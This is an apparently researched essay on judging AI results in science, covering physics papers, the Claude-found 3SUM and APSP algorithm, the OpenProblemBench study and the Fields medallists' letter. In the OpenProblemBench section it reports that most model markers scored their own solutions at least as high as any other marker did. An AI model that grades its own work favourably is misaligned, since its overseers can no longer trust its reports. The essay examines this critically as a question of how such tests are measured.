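| Choosing the approach | Physicists found the loophole and derived the recursion; GPT-5.2 Pro apparently found the decay case | Schwartz chose the known method; Claude, GPT and Gemini planned the tasks |
| Finding the key step | GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the formula; the internal system found the proof | Claude derived the central formula after Schwartz located the error |
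| Carrying it out | Guevara did the small cases; the internal system wrote the proof | Claude, with GPT solving the hardest integral |
| Checking | Physicists | Schwartz, with help from all three models |

OpenAI's models contributed mainly at the key step of one project, after people had shown them where to look. Claude did most of the labour in the other project but could not be trusted to notice when the key step was wrong.

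The length of a prompt is a poor measure of guidance. Schwartz's instruction about the jets was short, but he had spent hours working out what it should say. The same problem affects other tests, such as FirstProof, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from early 2026. OpenAI claimed six correct answers out of ten, but Anthropic notes that one of OpenAI's prompts began, "Try using a BSS barrier type argument." That is a specific proof technique, so the person who wrote the prompt had chosen the approach.

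Even careful acknowledgments can lack the detail needed to assign credit accurately. Schwartz writes in his acknowledgments that Claude performed all the calculations, including the derivations of the central formula and the formula for low-energy radiation. In his account of the project, he adds that Claude's first central formula was wrong and that GPT solved the integral for the radiation. A reader who saw only the acknowledgments would give Claude too much credit for both formulas.

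### A new formula or a new method

Both papers contain new formulas that answer particular questions. In each case, the method, which people can also use to answer other questions, was mostly known.

Since the 1980s, physicists in the gluon paper's field have computed small cases, simplified them and looked for a pattern. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study, whom OpenAI quotes, had long thought that computers might automate this search for simple formulas. The proof has a better claim to originality because it applies an old technique in an unexpected place. As with Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, its value as a method depends on whether people can reuse it.

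*Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), the paper from Schwartz's project, describes itself as the first complete treatment of its kind. But it builds on 1997 work by Catani and Webber and uses a general method that Schwartz had developed with Bhattacharya and Zhang. Its central formula is a new factorization theorem that other physicists can use for further predictions, but Claude reached it by adapting that published method under Schwartz's supervision.

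### Choosing problems that suit the model

After supervising Claude through a problem he had picked, Schwartz instead let Claude look for problems suited to what current models do well. He describes this in *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), published on 1 October. This led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations appear in many sciences, and Claude found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields.

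This is a sensible way to get useful work from a model. On 4gravitons, von Hippel similarly advises readers that if they think someone with better programming skills or expertise in another field could solve their problem, AI probably can too. But choosing problems this way makes a success rate much harder to interpret.

Suppose a field has 100 open problems, 20 of which suit the model. The model can solve 18 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. A tester who tried all 100 would report a success rate of 26%, while one who tried only the suitable ones would report 90%. Both figures are correct, but the second applies only to problems that someone has already recognised as suitable.

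The two papers give no success rate. Strominger chose a problem that the group had failed to solve but that was clear enough to explain to an AI. Lupsasca expected the model to fail, so the group hadn't picked the problem as an easy success, though Arkani-Hamed later judged it especially well suited to AI. Schwartz deliberately picked a safe problem. In the same account, he says he has since been trying more ambitious ones and that most of these attempts fail.

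Choosing problems for their suitability can also make the results less important. At first, many of the connections Claude found for BootLoops were technically correct but of little scientific interest. Schwartz had to bring in specialists from the other fields to steer the work towards questions they cared about.

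## Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths: problems that only a new method can solve

The two particle-physics papers gave new formulas, and specialists then had to work out how much of the method behind each was new. For some problems, the answer is itself a method. If computer scientists want a procedure that does a task in fewer steps than any known one, a correct answer must contain something nobody has described before.

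In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) solved two famous problems of this kind. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* gives faster algorithms for 3SUM, a question about adding numbers, and for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), a question about routes in a network. An internal version of Anthropic's Claude had found the central algorithm.

### The standard algorithms

3SUM asks whether a list of n whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. Checking every triple takes about n³/6 additions, but sorting the list first avoids most of them. Take the sorted list

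−9, −4, −1, 3, 5, 8

We start with −9, so the other two numbers must add up to 9. We put one finger on the smallest remaining number, −4, and another on the largest, 8. Their sum is 4, which is too small, so we move the left finger up to −1. That gives 7, still too small, so we move it up again, to 3. The sum is now 11, which is too large, so we move the right finger down to 5. That gives 8, which is too small, and moving the left finger up brings the fingers together, so −9 is not part of any solution. For −4, the other two numbers must add up to 4. The first pair, −1 and 8, adds up to 7, which is too large, but −1 + 5 = 4, so −4, −1 and 5 are a solution.

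The fingers never move back, so each starting number takes at most n steps and the whole list takes at most n² steps. Doubling the length of the list quadruples the work.

APSP is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Suppose four towns have roads A–B of length 3, B–C of length 4, A–C of length 9 and C–D of length 2. The standard algorithm starts with a table of direct roads, then allows stops at one more town at a time. Stops at A don't help. Stops at B shorten the route from A to C from 9 to 7. Stops at C then give a route of 6 from B to D and one of 9 from A to D, and stops at D change nothing. For each of the n towns, the algorithm checks all n² entries in the table, so it makes n³ checks, or 64 here. Doubling the number of towns multiplies the number of checks by eight.

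### Why 2 and 3 looked like limits

Decades of research had sped up both algorithms only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n, so the exponents remained 2 for 3SUM and 3 for APSP. Researchers came to assume that no algorithm could lower either exponent by any fixed amount, and called these assumptions the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses.

The evidence for the 3SUM hypothesis was mostly that attempts to disprove it had failed. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published notes written two years earlier. They give two reasons for believing the hypothesis: many people had tried to beat n², and Gasarch thought it was true. Unfortunately, according to the notes, the hypothesis lacked a result like the one supporting the more famous belief that P ≠ NP, which shows that a fast algorithm for one problem would give fast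 algorithms for a vast class of others.

3SUM and APSP did have smaller families of this kind. A reduction from problem A to problem B solves A using any algorithm for B. If B has a fast algorithm, then so does A, and if A is hard, then so is B. Researchers in fine-grained complexity, the study of exactly how fast algorithms can be, mostly used reductions to show that problems were hard. They assumed that 3SUM or APSP was hard and concluded that many other problems were too. In February 2026, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul, Vassilevska Williams and colleagues still called the 3SUM hypothesis central to the field in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*.

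There was also mathematical evidence on both sides. An algorithm that learns about the list only by testing combinations of three numbers at a time needs about n² tests, but if it can combine six, roughly n(log n)² tests are enough. The second result didn't give a fast algorithm, because it doesn't count the work of choosing the tests, but it suggested that the n² limit might come from the restriction to three numbers.

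### From sums and routes to a table

The new algorithm begins with reductions that other researchers had published. Both 3SUM and APSP reduce to Exact Triangle, the problem of deciding whether a network with a number on each link contains three mutually linked points whose links' numbers add up to zero. On 10 August 2026, *Exact-Weight Triangle*, an entry in an online list of open problems, still gave n³ as the record and noted that a lower exponent would refute both hypotheses.

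The algorithm next replaces each number with its remainder after division by a small prime. For any real solution, the remainders add up to a multiple of that prime. For example, 10, −4 and −6 add up to zero, and their remainders after division by 7 are 3, 3 and 1, which add up to 7. Some false solutions, such as 10, −4 and 1, also pass this test, so the algorithm picks a prime that lets few of them pass and individually checks the ones that do.

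Since there are only a few possible remainders, the algorithm can sort the links by remainder and then discard the numbers. It then uses only the links to find which pairs of points in a long list have a common neighbour in a small third group.

Multiplying two tables gives the answer. The first table has N rows, one for each point on one side, and D columns, one for each member of the small group. Each entry is 1 if the two points are linked and 0 otherwise. The second table is filled in the same way, with D rows for the small group and N columns for the points on the other side. Multiplying a row of the first table by a column of the second, entry by entry, and adding the results gives the number of common neighbours of the two points they represent.

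The full product has N² entries, but the algorithm needs only about N²/√D of them, or one in ten if D is 100. Calculating these separately takes 100 multiplications each, or 10N² altogether. Fast matrix multiplication gets the whole product in slightly more than N² operations, but it can't take fewer than N² because it has to write down every entry. To take fewer, an algorithm has to calculate only the entries it needs and still share work among them.

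### Sharing work among the wanted entries

The sharing relies on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, use a small version of it. Suppose a wanted entry is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂, choose any five numbers x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and for j = 1, 2 and 3 let

Sⱼ = (x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ

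Then

S₁ + S₂ + S₃ − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂

For example, if the p's are 2 and 3 and the q's are 5 and 7, the entry is 10 + 21 = 31. If the x's are 1 and 4 and the y's are 1, 2 and 3, the three sums are 20, 38 and 3. They add up to 61, and subtracting 5 × 6 leaves 31.

This takes seven multiplications instead of two. But the x's and y's can be anything, and Karingula and Lovett choose them so that six of the seven products also appear in the formulas for other entries. Each shared product is used for k entries, where k is a number they can choose, so the shared products take only 6/k multiplications per entry. The seventh product is used for only one entry, and the algorithm skips it if that entry isn't needed.

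With k = 81 there are about 0.074 shared products per entry. Suppose 100,000 of every million entries are wanted. Cutting each wanted entry's calculation into two halves gives 200,000 half-length calculations. The identity requires 100,000 private ones and at most 74,000 shared ones, for a total of at most 174,000.

The letters in the identity can also stand for whole blocks of a table. The algorithm can therefore apply the identity again to each smaller product, halving D and reducing the work further each time. It skips any branch that leads only to unwanted entries.

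Preparing sums such as x₁ + p₁ also takes work, but each sum depends on only one of the two tables, so the algorithm can prepare it once and use it many times. This work is negligible only if the tables are extremely long and thin. The main theorem requires N to be at least D¹⁸.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams use a larger version of the identity, which calculates nine products and a separate sum of four products with 10 multiplications instead of 13. Their algorithm finds the wanted entries in about N²/D^0.063 operations. After the reductions, the exponent is 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

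### A saving of 1.7 percent

For a list of n numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the work by a factor of n^0.0008. For a billion numbers, this is

(10⁹)^0.0008 = 10^0.0072 ≈ 1.017

so the old algorithm would take about 1.7% longer. It needs up to 10¹⁸ steps, which would take 32 years on a computer that does a billion steps a second. The new one would save about half a year. To halve the work, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

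Even the 1.7% is only theoretical, because an exponent describes how the work grows but leaves out constant factors. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the constants "enormous". The smallest D their main theorem allows is 4, which requires a table with 4¹⁸ rows, or about 69 billion. In Karingula and Lovett's version, a single step with k = 81 needs about 10²⁶ rows. For any list a computer can store, the two-finger method will almost certainly be faster.

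Claude's nine-loop calculation was cheap without a new method, whereas here a new method saves practically no computing.

The exponents soon fell further. *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172 and lossless reductions* (Majdoddin, 2026) notes that the original reductions pass on only a quarter of the table algorithm's saving for 3SUM and a sixth for APSP. Researchers had designed such reductions to prove that problems were hard, and any saving was enough for that. Majdoddin, working with public Claude models, found reductions that preserve the full saving. Combined with another of Schönhage's constructions, they give exponents of 1.9945 for 3SUM and 2.9945 for APSP. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists a 3SUM algorithm from 11 October with an exponent of 1.962 and a proof in Lean. For a billion numbers, it would be 2.2 times faster than a quadratic algorithm, again ignoring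 constant factors.

Gasarch suggests that researchers could now conjecture a limit of 1.5 for 3SUM, "At least until AI gives" an algorithm that beats it.

The result matters mainly because it refutes two central hypotheses. The same reductions that extended the assumption of hardness to other problems now extend the faster algorithm to dozens of them, including one that biologists use to compare RNA structures. For some other problems, the main reason to think them hard is gone, but there is still no faster algorithm. One example is deciding whether any three of n points in a plane lie on a line, for which the best known algorithm still takes about n² steps.

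### What the model proved and what the authors added

An Anthropic employee had asked the internal model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a problem related to Exact Triangle being hard. The model instead found a fast algorithm for that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, the session took 16 million output tokens and had no human input. At GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million, those tokens would cost $800. But the internal model has no public price, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams do not report how many other sessions produced no result.

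Anthropic sent the algorithm to the two authors in September under a confidentiality agreement and offered to pay them. The model's proof was correct but hard to read. It used more algebra than necessary, omitted many citations and reinvented things it could have cited. It also gave only a randomised algorithm, one that makes some choices by chance.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the proof and made the algorithm deterministic. They replaced the model's reduction from Exact Triangle with slightly modified versions of existing ones. They also strengthened the result so that the algorithm can prepare the two tables and then quickly answer questions about single entries not specified beforehand. With this version they refuted parts of three further conjectures that van den Brand, Nanongkai and Saranurak had proposed in 2019.

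After the paper was finished, an internal Anthropic model proved its main results in Lean. Readers therefore don't have to trust Anthropic or the authors on whether the algorithm works, though they still rely on Anthropic's account of what happened in the session.

### How close people had come

Vassilevska Williams had believed since 2019 that the three conjectures were false. She planned to refute them by taking a recursive method for multiplying matrices and skipping every branch that leads only to unwanted entries, which is also the core of Claude's algorithm. The plan failed with the identities that most modern work on matrix multiplication uses. A student, Shyan Akmal, tried a few others and wrote up the attempts, but the notes went unused from March 2023. Neither of them tried the identity that works, although it appears in a well-known 1982 paper by Don Coppersmith.

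After seeing Claude's proof, Vassilevska Williams gave Akmal's notes, Coppersmith's paper and the paper with the conjectures to two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Each refuted the conjectures in less than half an hour. After a second prompt, each found a fast algorithm for the triangle problem in another 30 to 45 minutes, and published reductions extend this result to 3SUM and APSP. Without the notes, both models failed in all three attempts. Vassilevska Williams concluded that she and Akmal had been about one hour of Claude's work away from the result.

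The experiment is good evidence that the plan in the notes was essential and that a public model could have completed it. It is weaker evidence that people were an hour away from the result, because the prompt included an instruction to use one of the two constructions in Coppersmith's paper, and by then Vassilevska Williams knew that one of them worked. Choosing that paper was the step people had missed for years. The internal model apparently had neither the notes nor the hint.

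### How new does a new method have to be?

Someone who doubts that the method is new can point to an earlier source for almost every part. The recursion comes from Volker Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices, and the identity from Schönhage and Coppersmith. Programmers have long skipped unneeded branches in similar calculations, such as the fast Fourier transform. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write of their section on reductions, "Almost nothing in this section is new." Even the plan for combining the parts existed in private notes. On this view, the model searched known material until it found two parts that worked together.

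The counterargument is that specialists wanted the result and had most of the parts, yet nobody had fitted them together. They also lacked a count of how many branches the wanted entries need. Skipping branches is useless if those entries still need nearly all of them, and with most identities they might. Alman and Vassilevska Williams single out this count as the new part of the recursion. It shows that entries share most of their branches, so a sparse set of wanted entries needs surprisingly few. Before anyone had done the count, there was no reason to think the procedure was fast.

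A correct answer to "find a faster algorithm" has to contain something new, but the new part could be a proof that an old procedure is faster than people had thought. The 3SUM algorithm is partly of this kind, since both the procedure and the argument for its speed adapt earlier work.

A scale is more useful here than a yes or no:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the programming | The 2026 factoring records, which used the number field sieve |
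| One step within a known strategy | The Beijing group's use of symmetry in the bootstrap |
| A combination of known parts, with a new argument for why it works | The 3SUM and APSP algorithms; Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture |
| A principle that other methods build on for decades | Strassen's recursive multiplication |

It seems fair to call the 3SUM algorithm a new method, though it owes an unusual amount to earlier work. Specialists could argue for moving it up a row because Akmal's notes already contained the strategy, but the notes were unpublished and stopped at identities that don't work. As further evidence that the method is new, other people built on it within weeks. Karingula and Lovett found a simpler version with the help of AI agents, and Majdoddin extended the approach to versions of 3SUM that replace ordinary addition with other operations. It will take years to find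 out whether the algorithm belongs in the last row.

The novelty of the model's next result of this type is harder to judge. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Researchers had assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with n. On 27 October, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this with an algorithm discovered by an internal Claude model, and a Lean proof confirms the result. According to a label on the paper, the text is primarily AI-generated and humans understand "some parts". The algorithm must contain something new, because no earlier one was this fast. But specialists can't say which step is new, or how far it goes beyond earlier work, until they understand the rest.

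## Why reports merge the three questions, and how a test can separate them

Anthropic labelled the 3-SAT paper as only partly understood, which separated the correctness of the result from the novelty of the method. Few reports of AI results are this careful. On 27 September 2026, the Chinese business outlet Yicai presented the nine-loop calculation as proof that AI can do work that used to need top physicists and large amounts of computing. But the cost given in the same article is far too low for a calculation that needs that much computing.

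### Where the confusion comes from

The habit of merging the questions comes from a time when a correct result was good evidence of a new method, so there was little need to ask about the two separately. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a joint letter posted by Tao (2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, write that solving a famous problem has been "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods". Many able people had already tried the known methods on such a problem, so whoever finally solved it had probably found a new one.

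AI weakens this inference, because a model can try known methods on thousands of problems and combine techniques from fields whose specialists rarely meet. How long a problem has been open is also a crude measure of difficulty, since it doesn't show how many people worked on it or how hard they tried. The Erdős–Sós conjecture was open for about 60 years, but its proof uses standard techniques.

A single pass mark makes the three questions even harder to separate. Readers who heard only that Claude had met von Hippel's challenge could easily assume that it got a correct result, worked within a small budget and used a new technique.

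Published costs often cover only the successes, as they did for the Erdős problems, and the company that runs the model usually decides what to publish. OpenAI evaluates its models on open problems during development, and in August it released what it called a selection of ten results. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by 21 September, less than four weeks after its training began, a newer model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The company chose the problems, ran the model, selected the results and wrote the announcements. The results can still be correct, and many have formal proofs, but outsiders know only what the company tells them about the budget and the method.

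Mathematicians organised the First Proof tests partly in response. Even in these tests, it was hard to decide which answers passed. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* says that the best model got "six or seven" of the ten problems in the second batch basically right.

Novelty is the easiest of the three to misjudge, because a grader can follow every step of a proof without knowing where the steps came from. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, the University of Chicago mathematician Calegari (2026) finds "some tremendous ideas" in the papers OpenAI released in October. But Calegari adds that the papers are atrociously written, break the field's rules on attribution and are in some cases wrong. If a paper omits its sources, a reader who doesn't know them will think everything in it is new.

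### OpenProblemBench: 82 open problems marked by models

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much a single score can leave out. It collects 82 unsolved problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. Seven models each wrote one solution to every problem, with no internet access, up to 12 hours per attempt and no fixed limit on tokens. Four models then marked all 574 solutions without reference answers. They classed each as solved, partly solved or unsolved, and graded partial solutions as trivial, nontrivial or a breakthrough.

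The table gives the number of problems that each marker judged solved.

| Solver | Marked by GPT-5.6 Sol | Marked by Kimi K3 | Marked by GLM 5.3 | Marked by Qwen 3.8 Max | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.5% |
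| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.4% |

Astra ranks first under all four markers, but the order below it depends on the marker. GPT-5.6 Sol credited the five models from other companies with a total of eight solutions, while the other three markers each credited them with 22 to 26. It also credited OpenAI's two models with 22, more than any other marker did. It may be better at finding gaps in weak proofs, or it may favour proofs written in the style of its own model family. Experts would have to read the solutions to find out which.

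All four markers were also contestants, and all but Qwen gave their own solutions a count at least as high as any other marker gave them.

All four markers accepted Astra's solutions to eight problems, and at least one accepted its solutions to 15. Its score could therefore be as low as 10% or as high as 18%, depending on how many markers must accept a solution. Even unanimous markers can be wrong, as one of Kimi's solutions illustrates. Kimi had checked a counting program against a brute-force count, but both used the same wrong convention. A separate identity exposed the mistake.

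The score also counts every problem equally. The list includes Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, alongside physics problems that require extending one published construction. By Qwen's marking, Astra solved eight of the 36 physics problems and one of the 46 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute the gap largely to their choice of problems. They wanted solutions that would be fairly easy to check, which in mathematics led them to choose broad, famous conjectures.

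#### An example from the physics of ice

One problem Astra apparently solved concerns Linus Pauling's estimate of the disorder in ice. It involves a network of n points, each with d links, where d is even. The problem is to count the ways to put an arrow on each link so that every point has as many arrows coming in as going out.

There are nd/2 links, so there are 2^(nd/2) ways to place the arrows. Write C for the number of ways to choose half of a point's d links. A single point then balances with probability C/2ᵈ. If we treat the points as independent, which they are not, the number of balanced arrangements is

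2^(nd/2) × (C/2ᵈ)ⁿ = (C/2^(d/2))ⁿ

For d = 4, C is 6 and the estimate is 1.5ⁿ, which is close to the exact count for a large square grid, about 1.54ⁿ. The open question was whether the error per point goes to zero as d grows, however large the network is.

Qwen proved this only for networks that are not too large compared with d. Astra first tried approaches that covered only special cases or left an error that did not disappear. It then found a bound on the error that shrinks as d grows and does not depend on n. All four markers accepted the proof as complete, but they did not assess whether its technique was new.

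#### Unequal resources and other limits

OpenProblemBench gives even less information about the budget. Its twelve-hour limit is on time, not money, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the runs differed in resources and software. To test the effect of software, they ran Qwen in two agent programs. GLM judged that Qwen solved seven problems with the first program and five with the second, including three solved only with the first and one solved only with the second. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than half the time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the software mattered. Yet the two-problem difference is larger than the gap between Qwen and GLM in the overall ranking.

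Li and colleagues describe their results as model judgments and say that independent experts must establish correctness and novelty. The markers may share errors, the literature search may have missed earlier solutions, and relevant material may have been in the models' training data. Li and colleagues also recommend comparing the models with human researchers and repeating the runs with equal budgets.

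These are problems of construct validity, psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks define an ability, choose tasks for it and score the answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. In OpenProblemBench, Qwen leads Kimi by half a problem on average, which is too small a difference to rank them.

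### The Fields medallists' letter and OpenAI's reply

The medallists published their letter on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. They write that the companies' push to solve problems "as a benchmark is detrimental to the science of mathematics". They see solving a problem as a means to understanding, and complain that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate new methods or cite earlier work. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Terence Tao, one of the 25 medallists, had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier.

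The letter is mainly about harm to mathematics, but part of its argument applies to measurement. Counting solved problems was a fair measure of understanding as long as people had to understand a problem to solve it. If a model can produce a correct proof that nobody has yet understood, the count can rise while understanding stays the same.

More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind who was not writing for the company, argues that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages that no one person has fully absorbed. Many mathematicians may have to work together to interpret an AI's proof, as they sometimes do with human ones.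 This is a fair point about mathematics, but the count of solved problems is still not a good measure of new methods, because the interpretation Nguyen describes takes time and companies announce their results before it happens.

Another medallist, Timothy Gowers, declined to sign and explained the decision in a post, *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026).

OpenAI responded by asking some mathematicians to form an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include Gowers and Martin Hairer, who had signed the letter. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the members have accepted no limits on what they say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

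OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the release of 6 October, that it drew on the group's advice. It published computing estimates, figures on how many problems it had attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. It also defended testing unreleased models on open problems, saying that it intends to give scientists access to the model and that the tests help it develop better tools for them.

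The Association for Human Mathematics, which mathematicians had launched in September, was not satisfied. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) points out that AGMAI's first advice began by saying that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. OpenAI had taken advice on how to publish such results but rejected the advice not to produce them. Still, the new figures are a real help in judging the budget.

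### A test that keeps the answers apart

A good test would settle most of the arguments before the AI starts. It would need five things:

1. **A registered problem and budget.** The organisers give an outside body the exact problem, the number of attempts, the spending limit, the human help allowed and the way they will check the answer. Medical researchers register clinical trials for similar reasons. On 4gravitons, von Hippel would also have accepted one more loop in gravitational-wave or collider physics. With a choice like that, a lab can try everything and announce whichever attempt works, so it should have to register each one.
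2. **An estimate of the known recipe's cost.** Specialists run the recipe on smaller cases, measure how the work grows and give a range for the full problem. This would have exposed the mistaken assumption about nine loops for perhaps a few hundred dollars.
3. **A run of the known recipe.** Someone carries out the recipe with good modern code and the same budget. If the full problem is too expensive, they go as far as the money allows.
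4. **Published logs and failures.** Outsiders need the prompts, the code, the bills and a list of every attempt.
5. **A separate grade for novelty.** Specialists in the problem's own field compare the procedure with earlier work. Ideally, they don't know whether a person or an AI produced it.

The third item does the most to separate the budget from the method. The two runs can turn out in four ways.

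| AI's run | Known recipe on the same budget | What follows about the method |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The budget did not require a new method, though the AI may still have found one |
| Succeeds | Fails | The AI saved work somewhere, through a new method or better programming |
| Fails | Succeeds | The AI could not carry out a recipe that was affordable |
| Fails | Fails | The budget may have been too small for any available method |

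Only the second outcome is a strong reason to look for a new method, and graders would still have to read the code. It would help to run the same model twice, once with instructions to follow the recipe and once free to choose. If both runs use the same amount of compute, the saving probably came from the programming.

Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, made comparisons of this kind for a different purpose. They gave 30 mathematics papers to Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to propose a new conjecture from each. In one set of runs, the agent had to keep a graph of how theorems build on one another, and in the other it could work as it liked. Every run was limited to $7, 150 steps and 60 minutes.

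Model judges preferred the conjectures from the graph runs in 63% of the comparisons that were not ties. But the two sets of agents had also read different papers, which might have explained the difference, so the team repeated the experiment with the same papers for both. The share fell to 58%, too close to an even split to rule out chance. Without the second comparison, readers might have credited the graph with a difference that came partly from the choice of papers.

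### Separate scores for interest, ambition and new mechanisms

The same study has a useful rubric for the fifth item. Its model referees score each conjecture separately from 1 to 3 on interest, how much it would advance understanding, ambition and new mechanisms. For ambition, 1 is a routine exercise, 2 a substantial project and 3 a major open problem. For new mechanisms, 1 means existing techniques clearly suffice, 2 means known techniques would need real adaptation, and 3 means a proof needs fundamentally new ideas.

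To call a conjecture new, a referee has to list the closest earlier results it found and explain how the conjecture goes beyond each of them. Otherwise, it has to say that it can't assess whether the conjecture is new. A model from another company then checks any serious objection. These rules would help when graders don't know the literature, because the grader has to search it and can say when it doesn't know.

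Excluding ties, judges preferred the conjectures from the graph runs 66% of the time for significance and 64% for ambition, but only 32% for plausibility. Separate scores are useful because a reader could not tell from the overall preference of 63% that judges found these conjectures less plausible.

Model judges don't replace experts, though. A mathematician who compared 12 pairs without knowing which was which agreed with the majority of the models on nine. The team's statistics imply that about half would match by chance, so the agreement is only moderate.

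The rubric was designed for conjectures, so its score for new mechanisms is a forecast of what a proof will need. For a challenge problem, specialists could give that score before the test and again after reading the solution. Von Hippel expected nine loops to need a novel technique, so his forecast would have been at least 2, but the direct route Claude took would score 1. A drop like that means the specialists overestimated the need for new mechanisms. If the score stays at 3, the AI has found something fundamentally new.

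### Does N=8 supergravity diverge at seven loops?

In his August 2026 post, von Hippel named a second problem, then still open, that would suit such a test. Supergravity combines gravity with supersymmetry. The N=8 version has eight supersymmetries, the most possible for a theory of gravity in four dimensions.

When physicists combine gravity with quantum theory, loops can produce infinities. In quantum electrodynamics, physicists can absorb every infinity into a few measured constants, such as the electron's charge and mass. Gravity requires more and more constants at higher orders, so the theory loses its power to predict. If N=8 supergravity had no infinities at any order, it would be the first theory of gravity based on point particles to avoid this problem, although it does not describe our world.

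An infinity multiplies an expression that contains a certain number of powers of momentum. For L loops in D dimensions of spacetime, the number is

(D − 2) × L + 2

In four dimensions this is 2L + 2. The theory's known symmetries exclude every candidate with fewer than 16 powers, so the first infinity they permit is at 2L + 2 = 16, or L = 7.

#### The five-loop result

Physicists can study the question with fewer loops by calculating in more dimensions, where infinities appear sooner. The number of dimensions in the formulas need not be whole. At two, three and four loops, the first infinity appears in 7, 6 and 5.5 dimensions, which fits the formula D = 4 + 6/L for L loops. The formula always gives more than 4, so if the pattern had continued, the theory would have had no infinities in four dimensions.

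For five loops, the formula puts the first infinity at 5.2 dimensions, but Bern, Carrasco and colleagues (2018), in *Ultraviolet Properties of N=8 Supergravity at Five Loops*, found it at 4.8. In 4.8 dimensions the number of powers is 2.8 × 5 + 2 = 16, the same as for seven loops in four dimensions. So an infinity of the type that the symmetries permit at seven loops in four dimensions does occur at five loops in 4.8 dimensions.

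This makes an infinity at seven loops more likely but doesn't prove it. Two theories with less supersymmetry are finite in four dimensions at orders where standard symmetry arguments seemed to permit an infinity: N=4 supergravity at three loops and N=5 supergravity at four. Something similar could happen at seven loops.

#### Two hard stages

The solver first has to write down what to integrate. Physicists usually build gravity expressions with the double copy, which in effect multiplies two expressions from a simpler theory of gluons. The standard version needs the gluon expression in a special form. Nobody had found that form at five loops, so Bern and colleagues used a more general version they had developed for the purpose.

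The second stage is to extract the infinity from an enormous number of integrals, using linear equations to reduce them to a few. The work in both stages grows steeply with each loop, and seven loops is two more than in the published result. Bern and colleagues noticed relations between the integrals that control the infinities at different numbers of loops, and suggested that these relations might let physicists skip the first stage.

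### Why a yes-or-no answer is easy to guess

Whether the theory diverges is a yes-or-no question, so a model could be right half the time by guessing. A model whose training data described the five-loop result might do better by answering yes.

Nobody could guess the nine-loop amplitude, which has more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients even in compressed form. If someone had narrowed just ten unrelated coefficients down to whole numbers from −10 to 10, the chance of guessing all ten would still be one in 21¹⁰, or about one in 17 trillion.

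A fair test on supergravity would therefore require the solver to give the coefficient of any infinity, as well as say whether there is one. The five-loop infinity has a definite coefficient, which contains the factor 629/25 and multiplies a sum of two positive integrals. A seven-loop infinity would have its own coefficient, and a solver would be very unlikely to guess it.

But if the theory is finite at seven loops, the coefficient is zero, which is easy to guess, so the evidence has to come from the working. The solver would have to supply the expression from the first stage, which other physicists can check by cutting its diagrams into smaller amplitudes they already know. The solver would also have to list the separate contributions that cancel to give zero.

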